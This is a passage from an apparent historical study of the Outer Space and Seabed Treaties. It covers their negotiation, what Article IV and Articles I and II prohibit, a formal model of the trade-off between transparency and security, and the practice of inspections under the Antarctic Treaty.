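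Much of the meeting concerned the Joint Chiefs' preference for "weapons of mass destruction" over "nuclear weapons". General Barksdale Hamlett, representing them, said that "weapons of mass destruction" was the broader term, but he also admitted that the Chiefs had wanted to reserve the right to orbit small nuclear weapons. The State Department's *Editorial Note* connects the wording to a wish to keep open the option of nuclear anti-satellite weapons. At the meeting, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, mentioned anti-missile weapons, an option he thought unlikely.

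Hamlett also worried that a reference to nuclear weapons might cause confusion about nuclear rocket engines. Wiesner said this could affect only Orion, a proposed spacecraft propelled by nuclear explosions, and that nobody took it seriously. Fisher added that the test-ban treaty already prohibited Orion.

The principals discussed both reasons for the vaguer wording and accepted neither. Paul Nitze of the Defense Department acknowledged that nobody had a clear idea why the interpretation should remain open. Wiesner doubted that any definition could distinguish between twenty small missiles hitting a city and one large one. Rusk said that people would understand the term to include all nuclear weapons. If the United States could not say so when asked, he added, "we had better not go into the arrangement at all". Hamlett agreed. The principals decided that the United States could also accept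 an explicit reference to nuclear weapons, and the eventual resolution named both categories, so the phrase that might have left room for small nuclear weapons only extended the ban to other weapons.

Wiesner gave another reason not to leave room for nuclear-armed defensive satellites. Without inspection, the United States could not easily tell whether a given satellite carried a warhead, but it could count satellites. He said a basic consideration behind the arrangement was that few objects would be in orbit, and that there would be reason to worry if 100 to 500 appeared. Once governments made it legitimate to orbit large numbers of armed defensive satellites, he said, "you took away the one check on the arrangement".

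His reasoning allowed for some cheating. A country might hide one or two warheads among its scientific and communications satellites, but these would add little to an arsenal of thousands on the ground. A force large enough to matter would be visible. Watching for such a force was a sensible way to verify a ban on a weapon that neither side yet had, because there were few objects to suspect. This method has become less useful as civilian activity has grown, with SpaceX alone now operating thousands of satellites.

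Nitze suggested telling Congress that the resolution was not an obligation. Rusk warned against that argument because the Soviets would use it too. He preferred to say that the United States was starting at the bottom of a ladder of obligations and would see how far up it went. The administration needed a commitment weak enough to avoid a Senate vote but strong enough for the Soviet Union to take seriously.

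### From Resolution 1884 to the declaration of principles

The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 1884 by acclamation on 17 October 1963, a year to the day after Gromyko and Dobrynin had refused. *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1963), as the resolution is titled, welcomed the two governments' stated intentions and called on all states not to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on celestial bodies or elsewhere in space, or encourage others to do so. This was the first time the Assembly had applied the restraint to every country, but it was still only a request, with no inspection or ratification.

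The State Department's *Planning Implications for National Security of Outer Space in the 1970s*, written from "the perspective of 1963", recommended against orbiting weapons of mass destruction as long as the Soviet Union also refrained. If the United States developed an orbital weapon that radically changed the military balance in its favor, however, the paper held that the question of deployment should "of course be posed", provided that no binding agreement prohibited it. American planners did not foresee such a weapon, but they evidently thought that a treaty would constrain the United States more than the resolution's request did.

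The Assembly adopted a broader declaration of legal principles, resolution 1962 (XVIII), on 13 December 1963. The vote was unanimous, according to a State Department note. The declaration repeated the principles of 1961 and added that states were responsible for damage caused by their spacecraft and kept jurisdiction over them. It also described astronauts as "envoys of mankind" and called on states to help them in an emergency. It banned neither weapons nor reconnaissance satellites, although the Soviet Union had sought a ban on the satellites the year before. Much of the later treaty came from the two resolutions of 1963, one on weapons and the other on general conduct in space.

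The weapons resolution faced a test in 1965, when the Soviet Union paraded what it called orbital rockets through Moscow. An announcer claimed that their warheads could strike on the first or any other orbit. According to the ACDA paper of January 1966, Ambassador Llewellyn Thompson met Dobrynin three times to ask what the Soviet Union intended. Thompson asked for a public reaffirmation of the resolution but did not allege a violation. Dobrynin replied that the resolution contained "not a word" about developing or producing such weapons or supplying them to the armed forces. He accused the United States of planning to study orbital bombing aboard its proposed Manned Orbiting Laboratory, then promised that the Soviet Union would continue to comply as long as others did.

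The exchange suggests that a nonbinding resolution can affect how governments behave. Each side could cite the text to demand an explanation, and each felt obliged to give one. But Dobrynin was right about what the resolution allowed. The Americans had also preserved their freedom to do research, and they judged that the parades did not violate the resolution's express terms.

### The drafts of 1966

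Three years after the resolutions, the prospect of a Moon landing did more than orbital weapons to revive interest in a treaty. In December 1965 Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the UN, told the Assembly that a treaty on celestial bodies would become necessary within a few years. Less than two months later a Soviet spacecraft made the first soft landing on the Moon. Buono's chapter *A Celestial Magna Carta* reports that American officials wanted to rule out territorial claims before people landed there. President Johnson proposed a treaty on 7 May 1966, borrowing from the Antarctic Treaty and the UN resolutions.

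The United States and the Soviet Union submitted drafts on 16 June. Goldberg later estimated that the two sides agreed on about 80 percent of the content when talks opened in Geneva the following month. Negotiators had copied some provisions almost word for word from the resolutions and the Antarctic Treaty. The American draft applied only to celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of outer space. The United States accepted the wider scope because it did not conflict with any American plans.

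The hardest disputes were about access to facilities, not about weapons. The United States wanted full access to other countries' stations on the Moon, but the Soviet Union would allow visits only if they were reciprocal. The Soviet Union also demanded that any country hosting an American satellite-tracking station offer the same facilities to everyone. Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia, which had tracking agreements with the United States, objected. Rusk warned Gromyko that the superpowers might be the only two countries to sign.

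In the final bargain, the Soviet Union dropped its demand for equal access to tracking stations, and the United States accepted reciprocity and reasonable advance notice for visits on the Moon. Dembling (1997) dates the announcement of full agreement among the 28 members of the UN's outer space committee to 8 December 1966. The negotiation had taken less than six months. The earlier resolutions had saved time by settling much of the language, but they could not settle the practical questions of access, which arose only when governments began to write enforceable obligations.

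### What developing states changed

Between 1958 and 1967 the UN grew from 82 members to 123, and most of the new members had recently become independent. Many could not launch anything into space, but they had votes, and some had land that the space powers wanted for tracking or launch sites. Mexico had already shown that a country without a space program could influence the rules. In 1963 it drafted a treaty and introduced Resolution 1884, which reflected the superpowers' agreement.

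Brazil won the most lasting change. The Soviet draft's preamble said that space activities should benefit all peoples, whatever their level of development. A preamble explains a treaty's purpose but does not usually create obligations. Brazil asked the negotiators to move the provision into Article I, and they did. Bunn and Rhinelander base their case against strike weapons in orbit on that article.

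Other proposals failed or came back in weaker form. The United Arab Republic, as Egypt then called itself, wanted the space powers to commit to providing facilities to countries without space programs. It also sought to prohibit satellites from broadcasting hostile propaganda. India considered it "disastrous" that the weapons article did not cover conventional weapons, and Mongolia agreed. President William Tubman of Liberia called for a moratorium of up to ten years on space exploration, arguing that African countries would share the consequences of the superpowers' mistakes.

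Buono presents these countries as important contributors, which is fair for the treaty's general principles, but they had less influence on its military provisions. The superpowers had the rockets and would have to accept any limits on them, and they had already agreed in 1963 to ban only weapons of mass destruction. India could propose a wider ban but had nothing to offer in exchange. By contrast, the countries that hosted tracking stations could withhold something the superpowers needed, and their objections helped defeat the Soviet demand.

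### Reading Article IV

The first paragraph of Article IV contains three prohibitions. Parties "undertake not to" place objects carrying nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, install such weapons on celestial bodies, or station them in space "in any other manner", for example in orbit around the Sun. The language comes almost directly from Resolution 1884, which the treaty's preamble recalls. The main change is in the verb, from the Assembly's 1963 call on states "to refrain" to "undertake", which creates a legal duty for parties to the treaty.

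Article IV omits the Assembly's request that states not cause, encourage or participate in the orbiting of these weapons by others. It also does not prohibit developing or building them, so Dobrynin's defense of the orbital rockets applied to the treaty too.

The words "in orbit" and "station" exclude ordinary ballistic missiles from the ban. A long-range missile may carry its warhead through space, but the warhead falls back to Earth without entering orbit or being stationed in space. The superpowers could not have accepted a ban on nuclear weapons passing through space, because it would have outlawed the use of most of their missiles. The distinction was less clear for the fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS), a Soviet missile that put its warhead on an orbital path and brought it down before it completed a full orbit.

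The second paragraph of Article IV applies only to the Moon and other celestial bodies, which parties must use "exclusively for peaceful purposes". It forbids military bases, installations, fortifications and maneuvers there, as well as testing any type of weapon. As in Antarctica, military personnel may take part in scientific research or other peaceful activities. This exception was practical because many of the first astronauts and cosmonauts were military officers. Parties may also use any equipment or facility necessary for peaceful exploration.

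The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* interprets this paragraph as a prohibition on using celestial bodies for any military purpose. That is the natural reading, although the wording is slightly weaker than the Antarctic Treaty's. The Antarctic Treaty bans "any measures of a military nature" and lists bases and maneuvers as examples. Article IV has a list but no general ban, so whether it prohibits an unlisted activity depends on the meaning of "peaceful". The American government had decided in August 1962 that military activities in space could be peaceful if they were not aggressive, because it wanted to justify its reconnaissance satellites. A party could try to use the same argument for an unlisted military activity on the Moon.

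The article does not reserve orbit for peaceful purposes, so a government may put military satellites there and, on the usual reading, conventional weapons. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences also notes that the treaty does not address most types of anti-satellite weapons. The treaty bans weapons tests on celestial bodies but not in orbit, although the 1963 test-ban treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in space. Article III requires parties to follow international law, including the UN Charter. The Charter restricts the use of force but does not generally prevent countries from owning or deploying weapons.

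### The treaty becomes law

The General Assembly unanimously approved the text in Resolution 2222 on 19 December 1966. Like the earlier resolutions, this one created no binding obligations. It commended the treaty and asked for it to be opened for signature as soon as possible. The treaty opened for signature in Washington, London and Moscow on 27 January 1967. The United States still needed the Senate's approval, which Kennedy had avoided seeking in 1963.

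At the Senate hearings in March, the administration had to defend a ban it could not fully verify. Officials confirmed that the treaty gave the United States no right to inspect satellites for nuclear weapons. Strom Thurmond of South Carolina said the treaty would be "nothing more than a scrap of paper" to the Soviet Union. Deputy Secretary of Defense Cyrus Vance conceded that the Soviets could secretly orbit a small number of warheads, but said that so few would not pose a significant threat. Wiesner had made essentially the same calculation in 1963.

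General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, endorsed the treaty. The Chiefs had opposed even a declaration in 1962, but Wheeler could now assure senators that American military activities in space would continue and probably expand. He expected the United States to need more reconnaissance to check Soviet compliance and more research on anti-satellite weapons to counter the conventional weapons that remained lawful. Military support was easier to obtain because Article IV did not restrict these programs.

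The Senate approved the treaty on 25 April by 88 votes to 0. The vote for the test ban had been 80 to 19, and that agreement had stopped tests that the armed services and weapons laboratories valued. Under the 1963 arrangement, the United States had planned to inform the General Assembly if it changed its mind about orbital weapons. After the treaty took effect in October 1967, the United States had to give a year's notice before it could lawfully put such a weapon in orbit.

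## A partial ban: the Seabed Treaty

In August 1967, two months before the Outer Space Treaty took effect, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, proposed that governments reserve the deep seabed for peaceful purposes and use its resources for the benefit of mankind. Engineers were learning to work at greater depths, and no clear law determined who owned the oil and minerals there. According to *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website, people also feared that governments would install missile launchers on the ocean floor. That December, the General Assembly set up a committee to study the question, and a year later it made the committee permanent.

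Pardo had treated resources and weapons as parts of one problem, but the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to discuss weapons separately, in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva. The UN's seabed committee had 42 members. The Geneva committee had fewer than half as many, and the two superpowers co-chaired it. In March 1969 Smith sent the White House an American issues paper warning that inaction in Geneva would allow the UN committee to "seize control of the issue". That September he wrote that the Geneva committee needed a success, or the "impatient and excluded majority" at the UN might challenge a forum the two superpowers controlled.

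Governments also had a practical reason for the split. Rights to seabed resources depended on how far each country's jurisdiction extended from its coast, and governments were far from agreeing on this. They did not complete a general convention on the law of the sea until 1982, so a combined negotiation would probably have delayed the weapons treaty by years.

The superpowers disagreed about what "peaceful purposes" meant. At the UN in August 1968, the American delegate said the phrase did not exclude military activities in general, much as his government had argued about satellites. The Soviet Union proposed a resolution against all military uses of the seabed beyond territorial waters, and France suggested that the seabed be "non-militarized".

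### The two drafts of 1969

The Soviet Union presented a draft treaty in Geneva on 18 March 1969, and the United States presented its own on 22 May.

| | Soviet draft, March 1969 | American draft, May 1969 | Treaty, 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it prohibits | All military uses | Fixed weapons of mass destruction and their fixed launching platforms | Weapons of mass destruction, and facilities specifically designed for them |
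| Exempt coastal zone | 12 miles | 3 miles | 12 miles |
| Listening arrays | Unlawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Missile carriers that crawl along the bottom | Unlawful | Lawful | Unlawful, on the most likely reading |

Above all, the United States wanted to keep its listening arrays. Since the 1950s the US Navy had been laying lines of microphones on the ocean floor and connecting them by cable to stations ashore, where analysts could hear Soviet submarines hundreds of miles away. The system, known as SOSUS, was secret, and the American government considered it essential to national defense. The Soviet draft would have outlawed it. The arrays therefore complicated the American position much as reconnaissance satellites had in 1962.

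American diplomats mostly used other arguments in public. Adrian Fisher, who presented the American draft, said that navies had used the sea for almost all of recorded history, so total demilitarization of the seabed was "scarcely practical or attainable". He added that a narrow ban would be easier to verify, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Fourteenth Meeting* (1969). These arguments were reasonable, but the government was more direct with its allies. In *Telegram 75159 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* (1969), the State Department assured them that the ban would not affect "surveillance or deployment of missile submarines".

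The Soviet Union had less to lose from a complete ban than the United States. The Joint Chiefs of Staff believed that the United States had more military and commercial installations on the seabed than any other country, while the Soviets had little or nothing there to inspect. The Soviet Union could therefore propose reciprocal inspection of all seabed installations while giving up little itself. Its draft was also popular, since many countries without nuclear weapons favored demilitarization. But the Soviet Union wanted to keep control of its coastal waters. It claimed a 12-mile territorial sea and treated some large bodies of water, such as the White Sea, as internal.

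### The argument in Washington

In April 1969 Nixon ordered a study of whether a seabed treaty would serve American interests. Ware (1969), in *Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense*, forwarded a paper in which the Joint Chiefs opposed any such treaty. They had no current plan to put nuclear weapons on the seabed, but thought the United States might one day need to. They also thought a ban would favor the Soviet Union, which had more land for missile bases but poorer access to the deep ocean.

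The Chiefs' own staff expected them to lose that argument, so they also specified the terms that would do the least harm. Keeny and Halperin, in *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin* (1969), two members of the National Security Council staff, listed four disagreements between the Chiefs and Smith's agency, ACDA:

- ACDA wanted to ban all nuclear weapons on the seabed, while the Chiefs wanted to ban only fixed ones.
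- ACDA preferred an exempt zone of 12 miles, and the Chiefs preferred 3.
- ACDA wanted each party to have an exempt zone only along its own coast. The Chiefs wanted to exempt the waters off every coast, so that the United States could place weapons near an ally's shore.
- ACDA wanted a formal provision for inspection, and the Chiefs wanted none.

Keeny and Halperin thought none of these points was overriding. They predicted that if the United States began by banning only fixed weapons, it would eventually also ban systems that moved along the bottom, in return for the Soviet Union dropping its wider ban.

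The American draft of May followed the Chiefs on the first three points and offered only a right of observation on the fourth. A 3-mile zone would extend the ban over roughly 2 million more square miles than a 12-mile zone, and Fisher presented it as the more ambitious choice for that reason. The Defense Department preferred it for a different reason. Countries were claiming wider territorial seas, which threatened to enclose more than a hundred straits that American ships and aircraft used. The United States was willing to recognize a 12-mile territorial sea if other governments guaranteed passage through the straits, and the Pentagon did not want to accept 12 miles in an arms control treaty before it had that guarantee. State Department lawyers thought the treaty could use 12 miles for arms control purposes without affecting the negotiation over territorial seas.

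### The bargain

On 19 August the Soviet Union offered a new draft that banned only weapons of mass destruction, on condition that the United States accept a 12-mile zone. Smith urged his government to respond quickly. He wrote that most American allies also preferred 12 miles and that the Soviets might go back to demanding demilitarization if the United States hesitated. He did not expect much support for keeping the word "fixed" or for a record that permitted "bottom crawlers".

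The State Department's *Telegram 154165 From the Department of State to the Mission* (1969) set out the American terms on 11 September. The United States would accept 12 miles. It would drop the word "fixed" if the negotiating record made clear that submarines counted as ships even when they rested on the bottom. The United States also added the word "specifically" to the clause on prohibited facilities to keep the ban narrow.

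The result was close to what Keeny and Halperin had predicted. The United States kept the arrays it relied on and gave up crawling weapons, which it did not have. The Soviet Union dropped a proposal that the United States was never likely to accept, and got the coastal limit it already claimed. The Soviets also hoped that a seabed treaty would build support for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the nuclear powers had promised to negotiate an end to the arms race. When the Soviet delegate, Alexei Roshchin, presented the joint draft on 7 October, he said it showed that they were keeping this promise.

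### What the other governments changed

The Geneva committee had gained eight members that summer and changed its name to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament. Many members were unhappy to receive a text that the superpowers had already settled between themselves. Canada submitted a paper on verification the next day. On 16 October, Sweden proposed an additional article on continuing talks toward a wider ban (Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, 1969). The superpowers revised their draft three times before it reached a vote.

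One revision closed a gap along the coast. The joint October draft applied only beyond 12 miles from the coast, but many countries, including the United States, claimed only 3 miles of territorial sea. In the 9 miles between, a foreign government could have planted a nuclear weapon without breaking the treaty. American officials had proposed a remedy in September, but the draft did not include it. The remedy appears in the revised text in the State Department's April 1970 *Telegram 1145 From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*.

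By then the superpowers had also given up a veto over amendments. Under the October draft, an amendment would have needed the approval of every nuclear power that joined the treaty, but the April text required only a majority of the parties. It also restored a conference to review the treaty after five years, which the United States had proposed in May 1969 and agreed to drop in September.

Sweden had to wait longer for an obligation to continue negotiations. In April 1970 the promise was still only in the preamble, but the final treaty made it binding in Article V. Brazil had similarly persuaded negotiators of the Outer Space Treaty to move the sharing of benefits from the preamble into Article I. Other late changes to the Seabed Treaty gave coastal states an explicit right to take part when parties investigate a suspicious object in their region, and allowed verification through UN procedures.

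These changes gave smaller countries more influence over how the treaty would operate, but did not alter the bargain over weapons. Article V commits the parties to negotiate "in good faith" about further measures, but it neither requires them to reach agreement nor promises full demilitarization. Those negotiations have not produced a second seabed treaty.

### What Articles I and II prohibit

The hard cases are about the meaning of two phrases in Article I. Parties may not "emplant or emplace" the forbidden weapons, and the ban on structures, launchers and other facilities covers only those "specifically designed for storing, testing or using such weapons". The treaty defines neither phrase, so some cases depend on what delegates said when they introduced the text. The best guide is the American delegate James Leonard's explanation of 7 October 1969, in the Conference of the Committee on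 Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Fortieth Meeting* (1969). The first five cases below concern the seabed more than 12 miles from any coast.

A nuclear mine on the seabed is unlawful because it is a nuclear weapon emplaced there. Leonard said the ban also covers a nuclear mine that floats above the seabed but is anchored to it. A freely drifting nuclear mine would presumably fall outside the ban because it would have no connection to the seabed.

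A conventional mine is lawful under this treaty because it is not a weapon of mass destruction, although the laws of war restrict how navies may use it. Leonard said that a launcher designed for nuclear weapons is unlawful even if it can also fire conventional ones, and the treaty prohibits it even when empty. But a launcher designed for conventional missiles is not "specifically designed" for nuclear weapons, so it seems to be lawful until someone brings a nuclear warhead to it, even if crews could easily switch it to nuclear use.

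A submarine may lawfully rest on the seabed, even if it carries nuclear missiles. The treaty does not mention submarines, so their status depends on what "emplace" means. Leonard said that submarines were like any other ships and would not violate the treaty by anchoring to the seabed or resting on it, and the Soviet Union had agreed to help establish this understanding. A submarine could sit on the ocean floor with missiles that a party could not lawfully put in a fixed launcher beside it. This makes little sense as a way to keep nuclear weapons off the seabed, but the United States and the Soviet Union both depended on missile submarines and would not have signed a treaty that restricted them.

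A missile carrier that crawls along the seabed is probably unlawful. The original American draft would have permitted it because it banned only "fixed" weapons, but the final text omits that word. Leonard's exception for ships covered vehicles "which can navigate in the water above the sea-bed", which a pure crawler cannot do. The State Department had told its diplomats that the exception excluded vehicles that could navigate only in contact with the seabed, but instructed them to mention this only if asked. However, "emplace" is an odd word for something that keeps moving, which weakens this reading. A vehicle that could both crawl and swim would be a harder case, because its owner could call it a submarine.

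A listening array is lawful because it is not a weapon. The treaty bans a facility for using nuclear weapons only if it is "specifically" designed for that purpose, and the arrays were not. Without that word, a critic could have argued that the ban covered them, because the US Navy used them to find submarines and some of its anti-submarine weapons were nuclear. Leonard also said that parties did not have to disclose seabed activities that were consistent with the treaty, which protected the secrecy of the system.

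The treaty allows a coastal state to place nuclear weapons anywhere on the seabed within 12 miles of its own shore. Within that zone, other countries may place them only on "the sea-bed beneath its territorial waters", and they would still need the coastal state's permission under ordinary international law. If a country claimed 3 miles of territorial sea, an ally could, with its consent, put a launcher 2 miles from its coast but not 8 miles from it. The exception preserved the option of placing weapons in an ally's waters, which the Chiefs had wanted. In May 1969 the State Department had told its diplomats that the American draft left this option open, but to confirm this only if asked.

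Article II requires the 12 miles to be measured according to the 1958 convention on the territorial sea, but it does not settle where the measurement begins. Countries normally start from the low-water line along the coast. But if the White Sea were internal Soviet water, the zone would begin at its mouth, and the whole sea would be exempt. The Joint Chiefs feared that the Soviet Union might use the same argument for the much larger Sea of Okhotsk. In September 1969 the United States proposed the low-water line as the only baseline, but the final treaty refers to the convention and to international law in general. Under Article IV, nothing in the treaty supports or weakens any country's maritime claims. This made agreement easier but left the treaty's boundary uncertain in some of the waters that most worried American planners.

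### The vote and the reviews

The General Assembly approved the treaty on 7 December 1970 by 104 votes to 2. El Salvador and Peru voted against it, Ecuador and France abstained, and none of the four signed it.

The three Latin American countries claimed rights over the sea out to 200 miles. They had reason to dislike a treaty that used a 12-mile limit, even one with a disclaimer that it did not affect their claims. The Pentagon had also doubted that a disclaimer would be enough, though its concern was claims like theirs. But these claims do not fully explain the votes. Argentina and Brazil made similar claims and still signed the treaty, perhaps because they had taken part in the Geneva negotiations and could defend their interests there.

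France had suggested a wider ban and had never taken its seat on the Geneva committee. The government in Beijing did not yet represent China at the UN, and it did not join the treaty until 1991. Two of the five nuclear powers were therefore outside the treaty when it took effect. The issues paper of March 1969 had anticipated this and judged that it had little military importance, because the United States already had overwhelming forces for retaliation and would not need to answer a Chinese seabed weapon with one of its own.

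The parties held their first review conference in Geneva in the summer of 1977 and concluded that the treaty's first five years had shown it to be effective. A second conference, in 1983, called it an important and effective measure. A third reached much the same conclusion in 1989, when the parties also agreed not to meet again before 1996. NTI's *Seabed Treaty* reports that the Conference on Disarmament, the successor to the Geneva committee, informally considered further measures in 1992 and saw no need for a fourth review.

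## Rights to inspect and rights to observe

The parties to the Seabed Treaty judged it effective in 1977, although none of them had the right to open a suspicious structure on the ocean floor if a known owner objected. In Antarctica, inspectors may enter any station unannounced. The Outer Space Treaty gives its parties a right to visit one another's bases on the Moon, but not to examine anything in orbit.

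These rights differ greatly in strength. Inspectors who arrive without warning leave the owner little time to hide anything, whereas a visit arranged in advance lets the owner prepare and sometimes refuse. Observers in an aircraft overhead or a ship nearby learn only what they can see from outside. A government needs no permission to use its own satellites, radars and underwater microphones, which negotiators later called "national technical means", but few governments had such equipment in the 1960s.

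| | Antarctic Treaty | Outer Space Treaty | Seabed Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access without notice | All stations, installations and equipment; ships and aircraft where they load or unload | None | None |
| Access by prior arrangement | Unnecessary | Facilities and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies, on a basis of reciprocity | If the parties concerned agree, or if nobody can identify the owner |
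| Observation from outside | From the air, anywhere and at any time | Requests to track spacecraft, which the host may refuse | Any activity beyond the 12-mile zone, without interference |
| Own satellites and sensors | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Expressly allowed |

Under Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty, each consultative party appoints its own nationals as observers and tells the other parties their names. All areas are "open at all times to inspection" (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2023). Article VIII leaves observers under the jurisdiction of their own country, so a country that claims territory there cannot prosecute them for trespassing. *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, written by a former State Department official for the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the United States insisted on national teams because joint inspections with other countries had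 gone badly during the Korean War. Article VII also requires governments to give advance notice of their expeditions, their stations and any military personnel or equipment they plan to bring.

Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty opens stations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon to other parties, but visitors must give reasonable notice so that the hosts can take safety precautions. Access is reciprocal, so a party cannot demand entry to others' stations while closing its own. Article X, on observing the flight of space objects, lets a party ask to track its own spacecraft from another country's territory, on terms the two must agree. It does not give parties a right to watch a rival's launches. The provision is what remained of the Soviet demand for equal access to tracking stations.

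The Seabed Treaty's Article III, which NTI reproduces, is longer and gives less access. If a Swedish ship finds an unexplained structure in the middle of the Atlantic, Sweden may observe it without interfering. If reasonable doubts remain, Sweden and the owner must consult, and if that fails, Sweden notifies all the other parties and seeks agreement on further steps, which may include an inspection. Countries in the region and any other party may take part. If inquiries fail to identify the owner, Sweden may inspect the structure after inviting the others to join. Sweden can take a serious unresolved question to the UN Security Council, where the United States and the Soviet Union each had a veto.

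The right to observe also begins only 12 miles from the coast, although part of the ban applies closer to shore. The negotiators did not extend this right when they closed the gap in the ban along the coast.

### Why access shrank

The United States wanted broad inspection rights in Antarctica partly to prepare for later arms control agreements. Phleger told the Senate that these rights would provide practical experience of international inspection, and he hoped the treaty would help with agreements on nuclear testing, surprise attack and general disarmament.

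The United States sought the same unrestricted access on the Moon. Musto recounts that the Soviet Union successfully argued that safety required visits to be reciprocal and approved in advance. Safety did justify notice, because a crew on the Moon would depend on a sealed shelter, which a spacecraft landing nearby without warning could damage. Even in Antarctica, inspectors normally tell a station shortly before they arrive. But safety did not justify reciprocity, since a visit is no more dangerous when the visitor's own station is closed to visits. Reciprocity instead meant that neither side had to admit a rival that would not admit it in return.

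Safety also had little to do with the lack of a right to inspect satellites. Inspectors could have safely examined them on the ground before launch, but the United States had already decided that such inspections would endanger its reconnaissance program.

Narrowing the seabed ban reduced the need for access. The original Soviet proposal would have excluded all military activity, so an inspector would have had to determine whether each cable and instrument served a navy. Under a ban on nuclear weapons and their launchers, states mainly had to monitor structures large enough to hold them. Physical inspection would also have been difficult, because opening a sealed installation thousands of feet down could flood it.

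### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, turn the conflict between transparency and security into a formal model. One state can arm in secret while another tries to detect it. The first state will keep an agreement not to arm if the expected loss from cheating is at least as large as the expected gain. With the notation slightly simplified, the condition is:

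δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons program succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects a program that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit the two states share by avoiding an arms race or a war, and they lose it if the agreement collapses. G is what the cheater gains by acquiring the weapon instead of being caught and punished, k is the cost of the program, and δ discounts the future. If a government's own intelligence makes τ high enough, the two states can make an agreement without inspections.

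If τ is too low, the state under suspicion can raise it by admitting inspectors. But beyond some level of openness, the other state gains more by exploiting what its inspectors learn than by keeping the agreement. An agreement with inspections is therefore possible only if some level of openness is high enough to expose cheating and low enough to be safe for the inspected state.

Inspection conflicts more with secrecy when a weapon is small, quick to build or hard to distinguish from civilian equipment, because inspectors then need more access. The conflict also grows when the host keeps other secrets at the same site, because each visit could expose them. The United States and the Soviet Union faced both problems in the 1980s, when they negotiated a ban on intermediate-range missiles. One Soviet factory made a banned missile and a permitted one that looked much like it. American engineers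 designed a sensor for the factory gate that could tell the two apart without revealing the permitted missile's technical details, which helped make the 1987 treaty possible.

Antarctica fits the theory well. In 1959 neither superpower had a working reconnaissance satellite, so each needed access to the other's stations to find out what they were doing. The stations also held few military secrets. Coe and Vaynman note in an appendix that inspections there did not threaten other Soviet military capabilities, and they take this as evidence that Soviet leaders did not reject inspection on principle. During the test-ban talks, the Soviet government had objected that compulsory inspections on its own territory would amount to espionage.

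In orbit, the trade-off was severe because inspection could have exposed reconnaissance satellites. But by Wiesner's reasoning, the few warheads the Soviet Union could hide there would hardly matter. In the model's terms, G was small, so a modest chance of detection was enough. Much the same was true of the seabed, where intrusive inspection could have exposed the American listening arrays, while a secret launcher would have added little to what missile submarines already provided.

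The Soviet Union's refusal to allow unannounced visits on the Moon is harder to explain, because neither government had secrets there in 1966. The Soviet Union may have wanted to protect future secrets, or its concern for safety may have been sincere.

The seabed and orbital cases are also weaker evidence for the theory than they seem. Coe and Vaynman assume that the first state would arm without an agreement, since otherwise nobody would need one. But American officials had no plans to put nuclear weapons in orbit or on the seabed, and a government that does not want a weapon will comply under almost any monitoring. The weak verification articles were probably adequate under the conditions of 1967 and 1971, but that does not show they would be adequate if a party came to want the weapon badly.

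### Who inspects Antarctica

New Zealand made the first inspection in 1963, at the American stations at McMurdo and the South Pole. The United States followed in 1964 with inspections that included two Soviet stations. Secretary of State Rusk reminded the American team that every country active in Antarctica had been friendly and cooperative. According to CSIS, officials wanted to show the Soviet Union that inspections need not be hostile, and they published the results.

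The Treaty Secretariat had counted 60 inspections by early 2024, according to CSIS. Twelve countries carried out inspections in the first three decades and 22 did so in the next three. CSIS credits the United States with 17 inspections, while the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Ensure Environmental Protections* (2024) gives 15. The difference may come from two inspections that the United States conducted jointly with Russia in 2012. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Treaty inspections* lists 12 Australian inspections since 1963, including one in 2010 in which a team observed a Russian station from the air.

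Totals also depend on whether one counts inspections or the sites visited. *Antarctic diplomacy*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports 11 inspections in 2019–20, but this is the number of sites that two teams, one American and one Australian, visited. Counted by sites, Britain leads by a wide margin, with 138 in eight inspections.

Argentina and Chile have conducted all their inspections inside the areas they claim, and Britain all but two. They know these areas best and can reach them most easily, but they presumably also want to know what foreigners are doing on land they regard as their own. The Soviet Union, which opposed inspections elsewhere, made little use of its right to inspect. The US State Department's *Antarctica* (2012) announced the first joint US-Russian inspection, which began on 23 January that year. China has inspected twice, in 1990 and 2015.

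### The American inspection of 2020

In December 2019 the United States sent the other governments the names of its inspectors and the agencies they worked for, but not their destinations. The team consisted of security specialists from the State Department and the Coast Guard and experts on Antarctic science and the environment. They prepared by reading each country's posts on the Electronic Information Exchange System, a website where the parties give notice of their activities.

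The team gave all three stations on its route notice about 36 hours before it reached the first, South Korea's Jang Bogo. The treaty does not require notice, but giving it reduces disruption and the risk of an accident on the way. By not notifying New Zealand, which claims the sector containing all three stations, the Americans made the point that a territorial claim gives no control over inspections.

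They also visited Italy's Mario Zucchelli station, a runway that Italy was building nearby, a protected natural area, and a Chinese station under construction on Inexpressible Island. Their hosts let them into every part of the stations. The inspectors found no weapons, military equipment or explosives. The Italian and South Korean stations had military personnel, which the treaty allows for peaceful purposes. The inspectors reported no violations of the provisions reserving Antarctica for peaceful purposes.

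Most of its advice was about other matters. It urged the Chinese station to communicate more with its neighbors, because the Americans at McMurdo did not want to divert people and aircraft to avoidable rescues. It also pressed China to complete an environmental evaluation, which China did in October 2021. Inspections now commonly have this emphasis. An environmental protocol that took effect in 1998 added its own inspection rules, and governments use the same visits to check compliance with both the protocol and the Antarctic Treaty.

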